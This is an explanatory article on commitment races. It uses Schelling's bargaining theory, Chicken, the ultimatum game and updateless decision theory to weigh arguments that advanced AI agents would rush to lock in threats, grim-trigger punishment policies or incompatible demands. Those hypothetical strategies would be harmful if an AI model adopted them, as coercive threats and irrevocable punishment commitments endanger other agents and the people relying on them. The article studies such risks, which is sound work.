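# Do commitment-race arguments apply to learned AI agents?

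## Commitment, Chicken and updateless choice

A commitment race is a situation in which each agent gains by committing itself before it learns what the others have committed to. If several agents do this at once, they may commit to incompatible demands and all end up worse off than if none had committed. In *The Commitment Races problem*, a LessWrong post, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that advanced AI systems could fall into such races. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences. Today's AI systems get their behaviour from training, which may or may not produce such agents, so it is an open question whether the argument applies to them. The question draws on the older theories of bargaining and rational choice.

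### Winning a bargain by giving up options

A commitment here is a restriction on one's own later choices that can be undone only at a loss, or not at all. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea central to the study of bargaining in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Between the lowest price a seller would take and the highest a buyer would pay, any price is better for both than no sale. Both know this, so at any price at least one of them would have given way a little further, and the other knows that too. Logic alone therefore does not pick a price. Schelling argued that one side often settles it by visibly and irreversibly giving up the freedom to concede, which explains his paradox that in bargaining "weakness is often strength".

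The essay later became a chapter of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he thought of the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, a history of the concept, also traces the essay to foreign-aid negotiations. Many readers know the idea from the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, and Fontaine dates its extension to military conflict to Schelling's summer at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, in 1957.

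The essay's main example is the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "not a cent more" does little good if the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. At $17,000, the buyer would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so walking away is better. A seller who understands this, and who would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, sells at $16,000.

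The bet works only if the seller can see it and the buyer cannot get out of it. Schelling pointed out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. A contract with an outsider may therefore just mean that the seller bargains with the outsider instead, unless that person is hard to reach.

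A commitment is credible if others have good reason to believe that the agent will carry it out. Plain threats often aren't credible. In an online textbook chapter, *Strategic moves and commitment*, a customer threatens to complain about poor service. Once the service has been poor, the customer gets a payoff of −1 from complaining and 1 from staying quiet, so the customer will stay quiet. The company can predict this, and it earns 2 from bad service and 1 from good, so it provides bad service whether or not the customer has made a threat.

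### Chicken

Schelling also described a driver who speeds up until stopping is impossible. If the other driver realises this, the other driver has to yield. In the more familiar version the driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in plain view. The game behind the story is Chicken: two drivers head towards each other, and each either dares (drives straight on) or swerves. With the payoffs used throughout, the first number in each cell going to driver A and the second to driver B, it looks like this:

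| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A dares** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because either could dare instead and get 4 rather than 3. Both daring is not an equilibrium either, because either driver could swerve and get 1 rather than −10. The two outcomes in which one driver dares and the other swerves are both equilibria. The rules do not favour either one, and each driver prefers the one in which it dares.

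In another equilibrium, both drivers randomise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes such a mixed strategy as flipping a weighted coin among the possible actions. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver dares. Daring then has an average payoff of 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 4 − 14*p*, and swerving has an average payoff of 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/12. If each driver dares one time in twelve, neither can do better by changing. Each then gets about 2.83 on average, and they crash in about one game in 144.

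If A throws out the steering wheel while B watches, B must choose between 1 and −10. B swerves, and A gets 4. This is A's Stackelberg payoff, the most a player can get by committing first against a rival who sees the commitment and responds in its own best interest. The name comes from a model of two competing firms in which one decides how much to produce and the other chooses its own quantity after seeing that decision (Heifetz 2012, *Commitment*). Each driver's Stackelberg payoff in Chicken is 4, but no cell of the table gives 4 to both.

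The advantage depends on who commits first and on what the other can see. If B had already thrown out a wheel on the far side of the car, where A could not see it, both would get −10. A driver who commits without knowing what the other has done risks this crash. If an uncommitted rival will swerve, committing to dare has an expected payoff of 4 − 14*p*, where *p* is now the chance that the rival has secretly committed too. The comparison with swerving is the same as before, so committing blind is worthwhile only if *p* is below one in twelve. With a milder crash, the threshold would be higher.

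### The ultimatum game

Chicken is symmetric, but the ultimatum game gives its players different roles, which makes it easier to see what a commitment changes. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum, say 100 units in whole numbers. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If they reject it, both players get nothing.

The standard prediction comes from reasoning backwards from the last move. A responder who cares only about its own payoff accepts an offer of 1 unit or more, because rejecting it yields 0. A proposer who foresees this offers 1 and keeps 99. An offer of 0 leaves the responder indifferent, so the prediction is usually given as an offer at or near zero. This reasoning assumes that the players know a good deal about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that players often have to learn a game's equilibrium from experience, and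 that a player who suspects the other has not learned it may have good reason to play differently.

The game has other Nash equilibria. Suppose the responder's strategy is to refuse anything below 40, and the proposer offers exactly 40. Neither gains by changing alone, since a lower offer would bring the proposer nothing. Backward reasoning rules this pair out because a responder who faced an offer of 30 would rather have 30 than nothing. The refusal is like the customer's threat to complain. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if it survives this check at every point in the game.

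A commitment can make the refusal credible. If the responder can bind itself to a minimum before the offer, and the proposer knows it, the responder should set the minimum at 99. The proposer then chooses between keeping 1 and keeping nothing, and offers 99. The responder's share rises from 1 to 99 under the same rules. The house buyer's bet worked the same way, by ensuring that the buyer would keep to a limit that the seller could otherwise have talked the buyer out of.

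The gain goes to whoever commits first. The proposer's offer is a kind of commitment because the rules do not allow a second offer, so a responder who sets a minimum above 1 after hearing an offer of 1 only loses that 1 unit. If the proposer irrevocably fixes an offer of 1 while the responder, out of contact, fixes a minimum of 99, there is no deal, because each has demanded 99 of the 100 units.

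### Choosing a policy instead of an act

So far, a player has needed some device, such as a bet or a missing steering wheel, to hold it to a choice it would later regret. Some decision theorists think a rational agent could stick to such a choice without a device. Their standard example is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging.

Omega is an imaginary being that predicts people's choices reliably and never lies. It tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the player for 100. On tails, it pays the player 1,000 only if it predicts that the player would have paid on heads. Should the player pay if the coin has come up heads?

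Before the toss, being disposed to pay looks better. A player who would pay loses 100 half the time and gains 1,000 half the time, an average gain of 450, while a player who would refuse gets nothing either way. After heads, though, paying costs 100 and brings nothing, because the tails case did not happen. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, posed the problem with the sides of the coin reversed and a prize of 10,000, so being disposed to pay was worth 4,950 on average. In his version, the player first hears of the game after the toss, when it is too late to sign a contract.

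The two best-known theories of rational choice both imply that an agent should not pay. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory by what it is evidence for. They can give different answers, as when a player of Chicken faces an exact copy of itself. An evidential agent treats its own daring as evidence that the copy will dare too, so it expects −10 from daring and 3 from swerving, and it swerves. A causal agent knows that its choice does not affect the copy's, so it treats the probability that the copy will dare as fixed, and dares if it puts that probability below one in twelve.

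In counterfactual mugging, causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay. Once the player knows that the coin landed heads, handing over 100 does not cause a payment of 1,000 and is not evidence of one. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same verdicts. It adds that if Omega will return for more rounds, a causal agent may pay now to improve its chances next time, so the puzzle has force only when the game is played once.

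Yet both kinds of agent would want to commit to paying if they had the chance before the toss. The causal agent would want to because committing would cause Omega to predict payment, and the evidential agent because committing would be evidence of a payout on tails. Each would therefore pay something to bind its later self, which will have the same goals and only one more piece of information.

An updateless agent doesn't have this conflict with its later self. It uses a fixed set of earlier beliefs, its prior, to choose the best policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation it may meet. It then follows that policy whatever it learns later. In the mugging, the prior gives heads and tails equal weight, so the policy of paying has an expected value of 450, and the agent pays even after seeing the coin. The agent still responds to what it sees, since a policy can call for different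 acts in different situations, but it doesn't use what it sees to choose a new policy. Intermediate agents update on some kinds of information and not on others.

Whether paying is rational remains in dispute. One argument for paying uses a modified game in which Omega asks for 100 however the coin lands, then pays 1,000 if the player would also have paid had it landed the other way. A player who gives weight to the outcome that did not happen always ends up 900 ahead, and one who gives it no weight gets nothing. The objection to paying is that, in the original game, a player who sees heads knowingly hands over money for nothing. Intuitions also depend on how the puzzle is described. LessWrong's entry on the puzzle reports an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of their world and often made such requests.

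A further objection, from the discussion under Nesov's post, is that one can just as easily imagine a contrary being, "No-mega", that gives the prize to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the player will meet one or the other, and let *q* be the chance that it is No-mega. With the stakes used here, a policy of paying Omega is worth 450(1 − *q*) and a policy of refusing is worth 1,000*q*. Paying is better only if *q* is below 9/29, or about 31%. So an updateless agent does not pay as a matter of course. It pays if its prior makes Omega likely enough, and it goes on paying even if that prior was a poor guide to the world. (A variant of the puzzle replaces the coin with a mathematical fact that the agent has not yet worked out.)

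A responder who has just heard an offer of 1 is in much the same position as the player on heads. Accepting is better by 1 unit, but the responder would have done far better if the proposer had known beforehand that it would refuse. Suppose that some proposers can predict the responder's policy and offer the least it will accept, while the rest offer 1 to everybody. A responder who takes any positive offer always gets 1. One who refuses anything below 99 gets 99 from the predictors and nothing from the rest, which is better on average as long as more than one proposer in 99 is a predictor. An updateless responder who believes from the start that predictors are this common will turn down the 1, even though a predictor would have offered 99 and so this proposer cannot be one.

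### Three ways of being committed

Three different things can make an agent stick to a course it would otherwise abandon. The first is an external commitment, which changes the agent's circumstances but not how it chooses. The buyer's bet alters the payoffs, and the discarded wheel removes an option. The agent must find a commitment device in time, and others must be able to see it. The device may also fail, as when the third party releases the buyer.

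An agent that modifies itself changes how it chooses rather than its circumstances. People can do little of this at will, but a program that can edit its own code might do a great deal. Others will respond to the change only if they can inspect the program or predict what it will do. Like a contract, a self-modification happens at a particular time. A causal agent has reason to modify itself only for the effects of doing so, and these can't include changing predictions that others have already made.

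An updateless agent keeps its options and at each step picks the one its policy prescribes, without any act of binding. It can therefore pay in Nesov's version of the mugging, where it learns of the game too late to sign a contract or alter itself. A causal or evidential agent might also modify itself to become updateless. Kokotajlo compares this to making many commitments at once, which is why updateless agents, too, may race.

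### Racing, hesitating and ignoring

Agents that can commit, and that know others can, might behave in at least three ways. Schelling's essay has a case of each.

Racing means hurrying to commit before learning what the others have done. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If a buyer and seller there know each other's limits, each tries to be the first to make a binding offer. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" gets that price, unless the seller has already committed to $19,000 in the same way.

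Hesitating means holding back from a commitment for fear that the other side has made one too. In Schelling's example, the same two people bargain by post, and each oath binds when its writer signs it, before the other can read it. Their letters may cross, leaving them committed to different prices and unable to make a sale. Schelling observed that the mere possibility of simultaneous commitment discourages people from committing. It discourages some people less than others, since someone who cannot receive messages cannot be deterred by news that the other has signed.

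Ignoring a commitment means acting as one would have if the other side had not made it. An agent may do this because it has not heard of the commitment, does not believe it, or does not grasp what it implies. Schelling thought that real ignorance, obstinacy or disbelief could be the best protection against a threat, because threatening someone who will take no notice achieves little. This protection works only if the other side knows about it before committing to the threat. A driver in Chicken who never looks at the other car and always drives straight will do well against rivals who know this, but will crash into a rival who threw out the steering wheel before finding out.

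## The case that AI agents would race to commit

Schelling's bargainers might race, hesitate or ignore each other, depending on what they knew and how firmly they could bind themselves. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argued that advanced AI agents would be under strong pressure to race. He described his argument as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held". He did not say that a disastrous clash was the most likely outcome, but he thought the stakes justified much more work on preventing one.

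### Bullies and cowards

The argument is about consequentialists in a narrow sense, meaning agents that choose only by expected consequences and give no weight to how their options came about. When such an agent faces a threat, it compares what will happen if it gives in with what will happen if it refuses, and disregards the fact that someone created the threat to extract a concession.

Kokotajlo called consequentialist agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to a credible threat whenever refusing would be worse for them. The first to commit may therefore be able to exploit any rival that hasn't. Rivals have a reason to hurry too, because if a rival commits to refusing threats before anyone makes one, a bully that learns of this has nothing to gain by threatening it.

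Reputation usually limits this. Even a consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money to a school bully if that would invite more demands next week. Kokotajlo accepted that reputation has this effect in most everyday situations, where a single loss is small compared with its effect on later dealings. Reputation doesn't have this effect when one encounter matters more than all later ones combined, or when nobody else will hear about it.

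He added that repeated dealings do not guarantee protection, citing the folk theorem from game theory. It shows that patient players who keep meeting can sustain a very wide range of outcomes by punishing anyone who departs from them. If both players start out expecting A to punish any departure from A's favourite arrangement, A gets that arrangement. But the theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and fair outcomes are also possible.

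### Who counts as first

In this argument, which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned, not on clock time. Suppose a company builds agent A a year after agent B. A commits itself on its first day, before learning anything about other agents. B has spent the year studying how agents like A behave and has committed to nothing. When they meet, B knows that A will not back down, so B gives way. A counts as first because only B's choice depends on the other agent's.

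This makes thinking about a rival risky. An agent that works out what its rival will do may discover that the rival is going to dare whatever happens. If the agent is a consequentialist, it will then swerve. If it had instead committed to daring without thinking about the rival, the rival might have discovered that commitment and swerved.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a related move in which an agent makes itself unable to learn of its rival's commitments and shows the rival that it has done so. The rival then has less reason to commit to a high demand, since the demand can't influence an agent that won't hear of it. The danger is that the rival may do the same.

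Becoming updateless is the extreme case, because it is like making many commitments at once, including commitments about games the agent has not thought of. Kokotajlo argued that consequentialists therefore have a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as possible. If an updateless agent's prior says that many rivals back down when threatened, its policy will include threatening them.

No real agent can work out everything that follows from its beliefs, so it has to decide how long to think before it fixes its prior. If it stops early, it may choose a foolish policy, but if it keeps thinking, it may learn of a rival's commitment and lose the chance to influence the rival. Kokotajlo thought this pressure was worst in acausal bargaining, where agents that may never communicate respond to their models of each other. An agent cannot bluff in this setting because others can in effect watch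 it think.

Kokotajlo referred readers to Demski's earlier work on this problem. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* asks what happens when two agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT) meet. An updateless agent has an advantage over agents that learn their opponent's strategy and respond to it, because it has in effect decided first. Two updateless agents are more like people who write down their choices without seeing each other's. Each tries to settle its policy before it looks at any information, and Demski called the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

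Demski also pointed out that such a race makes the decision harder while leaving less time for it. An agent that may face ten situations, with two possible acts in each, has 1,024 policies to choose from. To commit first, it must choose quickly, and its policy must be simple enough for others to predict. It could in principle choose a policy of waiting until it knows more, and Demski allowed that deciding earlier is always better if deciding later remains one of the options. But the agent would have to recognise from its early beliefs that those beliefs were too poor to act on. Demski saw no assurance that it would, because logical induction, the best theory then available of how to reason about unsolved mathematical questions, gave almost no guarantees about beliefs formed after only a little thought.

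### Two ideas of bullying

Kokotajlo gives an example of a disaster with no aggressor, in which two AIs think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Many years later they meet, learn about each other and find themselves locked into all-out war.

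The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both standard accounts of a reasonable bargain. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. If two agents divide a sum of money that they value in the same way, both solutions give each agent half.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ in less symmetric cases. Suppose A and B are dividing 150 units of computing power. A could use all of it, B can use no more than 100, and every unit is worth the same to whoever uses it. The Nash solution gives each of them 75. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 90 and B 60, so each gets 60% of the most it could use. If A commits to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A claims 90 units and B claims 75, for a total of 165, and each has committed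 to punishing the other's claim.

If they had swapped standards, A would have claimed 75 and B 60, leaving 15 units unclaimed. So in this example, a disagreement about fairness leads to war only if each side holds the standard that favours it. That could happen by chance, but it is more likely if each agent's idea of fairness is biased towards its own interest.

One objection is that clever agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replied that agents do want to learn more before doing anything drastic, but they also want to influence others, which pushes them to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He compared this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot or let it grow. Both do better if the pot grows for a long time, but each would like to take it just before the other does. In the commitment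 race, the growing pot corresponds to the agents' knowledge of the world and of each other.

### Why human society may be a poor guide

People seldom carry out terrible threats, and most of them never fight a costly feud. Why expect worse from AI? Kokotajlo gave five reasons.

First, an AI could make far more drastic commitments than people can, by changing its code. It might adopt a "grim trigger", a rule of punishing a single offence forever. People can't summon such resolve at will. Kokotajlo mentioned a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asked readers to imagine that she could bind herself to carry out the threat. Second, an AI may find it easier to make others believe its commitments, especially if they can model its reasoning.

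Kokotajlo also argues that some AIs may be hard to retaliate against, which makes threats less risky for them. Reputation may restrain them less too, partly because a sufficiently devastating threat outweighs any concern for later dealings, and partly because an AI may not believe that there are other powerful agents around who would exploit a show of weakness. Finally, people do make brutal threats and get into costly fights, particularly where no authority prevents them, and Kokotajlo wanted AIs to do better than that.

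The first two reasons assume an agent that can rewrite itself and let others check the result. The two about power depend on the kind of world the AI enters. If many AIs of similar strength dealt with each other every day, they would have reputations to protect. The last is a reason to set a high standard for AI, but not a reason to expect AIs to behave worse than people.

Kokotajlo also considered the objection that an AI persuaded to "commit now, before the others do" might accept many other silly arguments for acting before it is too late, and so be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hoped this was right but did not want to count on it. An agent could be competent in general and still fall for the argument for committing early, which is sound in some situations.

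### When committing pays

The game of Chicken shows which situations those are. Let *s* be the chance that the rival is still uncommitted, will see the agent's commitment and will swerve. Otherwise (with probability 1 − *s*), the rival has already committed to daring and the two will crash. With the payoffs used earlier, committing has an expected payoff of 4*s* − 10(1 − *s*), or 14*s* − 10.

An agent that waits sees what the rival has done before choosing. If the rival has already committed, the agent swerves and gets 1. If not, the agent's payoff depends on what the rival does next. Suppose first that the rival stays uncommitted and both swerve, for 3 each. Waiting then yields 3*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + 2*s*, and committing is better only if *s* is above 11/12, or about 92%, the same threshold as in the earlier calculation for committing blind.

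Now suppose that the rival would use the delay to commit. An agent that waits must then swerve in either case, so waiting always yields a payoff of 1. Committing is better if *s* is above 11/14, or about 79%. The threshold has fallen even though the payoffs are the same.

| Chance *s* that the rival yields | Commit now | Wait, if the rival would also wait | Wait, if the rival would commit next |
|---|---|---|---|
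| 95% | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 85% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

This fall creates the race. At 85%, an agent holds back if it expects its rival to hold back. If it expects the rival to commit next, it commits and accepts a 15% chance of a crash that it would otherwise have avoided. If two agents reason this way at the same moment, both commit and get −10.

The agent can have reason to commit even if it isn't sure what the rival will do next. If *r* is the chance that an uncommitted rival would commit next, committing is the better choice when *s* is above 11/(12 + 2*r*). With *s* at 85%, the agent commits once *r* passes about 47%. Each agent's readiness to commit raises the other's estimate of *r*, so both can end up committing because each suspects the other will.

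The calculation also shows why agents might hesitate. If *s* is below 11/14, committing isn't worthwhile, whatever the agent expects its rival to do next. And evidence that a rival is about to commit is often evidence that it already has, which lowers *s*. An agent therefore has reason to race only if it thinks its rival will probably commit soon but probably hasn't yet.

A worse crash also discourages racing. If each driver lost 100 in a crash instead of 10, the two thresholds would be about 99% and 97%, and fear of the rival would change the decision only in the very narrow range between them. If each lost only 1, the thresholds would be 67% and 40%. So the prospect of a catastrophic war strongly deters AIs from committing, at least if they estimate these chances well. Kokotajlo worries about agents that commit before they have had time to make good estimates. A hasty agent could put *s*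 at 98% when the true figure is 80%.

### Two demands for 60%

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) gives a simpler version of the problem. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it, perhaps by deploying a subagent bound to instructions that others can audit. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has locked in, so both may lock in the 60% demand before either learns of the other's, leaving them with claims to 120% of the resource.

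Looking before committing does not remove the danger, because an AI may look too early to see the other's commitment. Suppose each AI picks a random moment to commit within a ten-day period and needs one day to verify the other's commitment. There is a 19% chance that the two moments are less than a day apart, which leaves neither AI enough time to verify the other's commitment before making its own. If fear of being second makes both pick random moments within the first two days, the chance rises to 75%.

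Two AIs would avoid the war if each promised to drop its demand should the other's prove incompatible. DiGiovanni argues that this promise may not help, because a rival that knows about it can make a high demand without risking war. An AI that foresees this may prefer to keep its demand unconditional.

Suppose the resource is worth 100 and war would leave both AIs with nothing. Two AIs with revocable demands settle for 50 each. An AI with a fixed demand for 60 gets it if its rival's demand is revocable, leaving the rival with 40, but two fixed demands lead to war. This is Chicken again, with fixing a demand in place of daring. If *f* is the chance that the rival's demand is fixed, an AI does better by fixing its own when *f* is below one in five. An AI gains more from fixing its demand when its rival can be pushed to concede more. If an AI with a revocable demand could be pushed down to 10,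 a rival could demand 90, and would do better by fixing that demand whenever *f* was below four in five.

DiGiovanni, in *Taboo "equilibrium"*, applies the same reasoning to an AI called Bob that could check a trusted server for the program his rival Alice will use to bargain. If Bob looks before choosing his own program, he can avoid conflict. But Alice may have told her program to demand more from anyone who looked first, because such a rival probably plans to accommodate whatever program he finds. Bob must choose between a worse deal and some risk of conflict, and his choice will depend on his beliefs and tolerance for risk. DiGiovanni does not conclude that conflict is inevitable or that risking it is rational.

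Neither AI in the 60% example has to be updateless. Each can learn from everything it sees and choose whatever has the best expected consequences at the time. Each AI is unaware of its rival's demand because verification takes time, whereas an updateless agent might know the demand and decline to let it change its policy. Neither AI needs a special principle to stick to its own demand later, because its successor is instructed to do so. DiGiovanni counts a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as another kind of commitment.

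The ability to commit can also prevent conflict. An AI could commit to cooperating with another AI if and only if the other has made the same commitment. Most of DiGiovanni's agenda concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that make them all better off, whatever their original strategies.

### What the argument needs

The argument has six premises, which can fail separately. The first five are necessary in some form, while the sixth only makes matters worse.

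1. *Agents choose only by consequences.* The race needs this of the rival above all, since committing pays only if the rival gives way once resistance would cost more. Perfect maximisers are not required. DiGiovanni's bargaining model does not assume that agents maximise expected utility, and its agents can still lock in incompatible demands. What the race needs is for agents to believe that enough of their rivals will yield. (Kokotajlo has since written that realistic agents will not start out as consequentialists unless someone builds them that way.)

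2. *Agents can bind themselves.* Without this, a threat is no better than the dissatisfied customer's. The means can be a contract, a change to the agent's own code or a successor with fixed instructions. Being able to edit oneself at will makes the problem worse because it makes drastic commitments cheap.

3. *Commitments are credible.* A commitment that nobody believes wins no concessions in a bargain, and it can still cause a crash. AIs that could read each other's source code would find credibility easier to achieve, but an audit or a trusted third party might be enough.

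4. *Agents model their rivals.* An agent has to expect that its rival will notice the commitment and understand what it implies. It must also see that the rival might commit first, or it will feel no hurry. A rough model is enough for both. Detailed models add to the pressure, because a rival can then respond to a commitment that it has only predicted.

5. *Agents care about outcomes beyond the present.* An agent usually commits first and collects the gain later, so an agent that gives no weight to later outcomes has little reason to bother. The size of the stakes matters in a less simple way. A very large prize can outweigh concern for reputation and encourage racing, while a very costly crash discourages it.

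6. *Agents are updateless.* The 60% example works without this premise. Updateless agents make the problem worse because they can be committed in every game at once on the strength of early beliefs.

A crash also requires that both agents be able to commit before either learns what the other has done. If every commitment became visible immediately, agents would still hurry to be first, but the slower one would see that it was too late and give way, resulting in a lopsided bargain rather than a war. DiGiovanni's bargaining model allows for a lag between making a commitment and the other agent learning of it. The model leaves out reputation, since only two agents interact at a time, and the choices of the AIs' developers, such as whether to train them to be cooperative.

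## The case that sound reasoning avoids the race

Kokotajlo argued that agents may rush to commit because each hopes the other will then give way. Some writers think a sound reasoner would not face this pressure. One view is that racers misunderstand what their own choices can bring about. Another is that the mistake is giving way, and that if agents refused in the right way, racers would gain nothing by committing first.

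### Acting as if one moved first

Suppose driver A in Chicken reasons, "B is clever and will work out what I am going to do. If I dare, B will expect it and swerve, and I get 4. If I swerve, B will expect that and dare, and I get 1. So I should dare." A is treating a simultaneous game as if A moved first. If B reasons the same way, both dare and get −10.

Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, explained what is wrong with this reasoning. The philosopher Edward McClennen thought it followed from a standard assumption of game theory, that a rational player's opponent will have foreseen whatever the player decides, and he took this as grounds for giving up the assumption. Gibbard replied that the assumption supports one conditional statement but not another that sounds much like it.

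The first reading is "If I am going to dare, B expects me to dare." Gibbard calls it epistemic because it concerns what A should believe after learning something. Suppose A is sure that A will do whatever is rational and that B knows what that is, but A has not yet worked it out. If A then learns that A will dare, A can infer that daring is rational and that B expects it.

The second reading is "If I were to dare, B would expect me to dare." It is subjunctive, because it concerns what would happen if A dared. Only this reading would give A a reason to dare, but A has no justification for believing it. If swerving is the rational choice, B expects A to swerve, and daring would only prove B wrong.

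Gibbard draws a parallel with a person who is slow but reliable at arithmetic and has won prizes of $58 and $67. To collect, the winner must tick the right total on a list that includes $125 and $130. The winner can correctly think, "If I am going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130." But ticking $130 for that reason would be wishful thinking, and the winner would collect nothing.

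According to Gibbard, the correct way to test a strategy is to hold the rival's best reply to it fixed and check whether any other strategy would do better against that reply. The faulty test lets the reply change with the strategy. In Chicken, only daring passes the faulty test, because it yields 4 when the rival replies by swerving, while swerving yields 1 when the rival replies by daring. Both strategies pass the correct test, because daring yields 4 and swerving 3 against a rival who swerves, while swerving yields 1 and daring −10 against a rival who dares. Gibbard has therefore removed one bad argument for daring without giving either driver a reason to swerve. A driver who puts the chance of a daring rival below one in twelve still does best to dare, and can reach that conclusion without the faulty test.

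AI systems might also make the second conditional true. If B reads A's program before choosing, then A really does move first, because B would have read something different if A's program had been different. But A needs B to swerve as well as expect A to dare, and B may be unable to swerve by the time it reads the program.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example in which two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. If both choose slot 1, the first assistant's user gets 3 and the second's gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives each user 1. If the assistants choose different slots, they don't meet and both users get 0. Each user submits a program that can read the other program before it picks a slot. A user could submit a stubborn program, which always picks that user's favourite slot,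 or a flexible one, which does the same unless the other program is the stubborn one, in which case it picks the other user's favourite.

If the first user thinks that the second will submit the flexible program with probability *c* and the stubborn one otherwise, a stubborn program is worth 3*c*. Always picking slot 2 is worth 1 against either. So the stubborn program is the better choice when *c* is above one in three. If both users think so, both programs are stubborn, each reads the other perfectly, and nobody meets. The users chose their programs at the same time, so being able to read came too late to help. (Reading may fail too: Gibbard noted that two robots with a full view of each other's programs cannot always both predict each other in time.)

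### Refusing just often enough

Kokotajlo thought it dangerous to learn about a rival, because an agent that discovers a commitment may give in to it. Yudkowsky disagrees in the case of an updateless agent. In a game of Chicken, if the agent's policy is to drive straight whatever the other driver does, seeing that driver throw the steering wheel out of the window does it no harm. He allows one exception, a rival who punishes the agent merely for having learned something and who would hurt itself by doing so.

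This answers the worry about knowledge, but the agent must still decide whether to let its behaviour depend on what it knows. A driver whose policy is to swerve when a rival throws out the steering wheel will meet many rivals who do so. By the earlier calculation, a policy of driving on is better only if at least 79% of rivals check the driver's policy before throwing out the wheel. That share depends on the rivals, and an updateless agent has to estimate it from its prior.

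Yudkowsky's other proposal is to accept unfair offers some of the time. Take an ultimatum game over 10 dollars, with a responder who thinks 5 each is fair. If the proposer tries to keep more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just below 5 divided by the amount the proposer would keep. A proposer who offers 4 and keeps 6 therefore has a slightly less than 5/6 chance of acceptance. That proposer expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6, or 5 dollars, and would have done better to offer 5. Committing early gains the proposer nothing, since the chance of acceptance depends only on the offer. Yudkowsky concluded that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to a rival that seems committed.

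The policy leaves the responder worse off when the proposer cannot change the offer, perhaps because the proposer fixed it long ago or never considers how others will respond.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Responder expects | Loss compared with always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 71% | 2.14 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 63% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.56 | 0.44 |

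If the offer is 4 dollars, both players get nothing about one time in six, which costs the responder 67 cents on average. A responder who refused every offer below 5 dollars would lose the full 4 dollars every time.

The loss is worth bearing if enough proposers adapt. Suppose some learn the responder's policy and make whatever offer suits them best, while the rest always offer 4. A responder who accepts everything gets 1 from the proposers who adapt and 4 from the others. Yudkowsky's responder gets 5 from those who adapt and 3.33 from the others, so it does better on average if more than about one proposer in seven adapts. Flat refusal does better than accepting everything only if more than half of the proposers adapt.

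The same policy makes disagreements about fairness much less dangerous. In the earlier example of two AIs dividing 150 units of computing power, A claimed 90 units and B thought that A deserved 75. If B accepts the claim with a probability just below 75/90, which is again 5/6, the certain war becomes about a one-in-six chance of no deal. When B does refuse, Yudkowsky would have it stop there and not look for ways to hurt A in return.

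The numbers are less favorable in Chicken, where each driver gets 3 if both swerve. To make throwing out the wheel worth less than that, the other driver must drive straight slightly more than one time in fourteen. Against a rival who has already thrown out the wheel, this policy lowers the driver's expected payoff from 1 to about 0.2. If a crash meant losing 100 instead of 10, driving straight about one time in a hundred would be enough, and the average loss would still be only about 1. But the driver would be accepting a 1% chance of catastrophe even though the rival has already committed and can no longer be deterred.

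In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act can be irrational even if it was rational to become someone who would do it. He described two people on a desert island, one of whom has a bomb and enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave could become a person who ignores threats. Parfit thought this change was rational if the master could see it, because the threats would then stop. But the master has a lapse of memory and repeats the threat to get a coconut. The former slave ignores it and both die. Parfit held that ignoring this threat was irrational.

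An updateless agent rejects the distinction because it judges each act only as part of a policy. Someone who sides with Parfit can still use Yudkowsky's policy, but they need something to hold them to it, which again raises the question of who is bound first.

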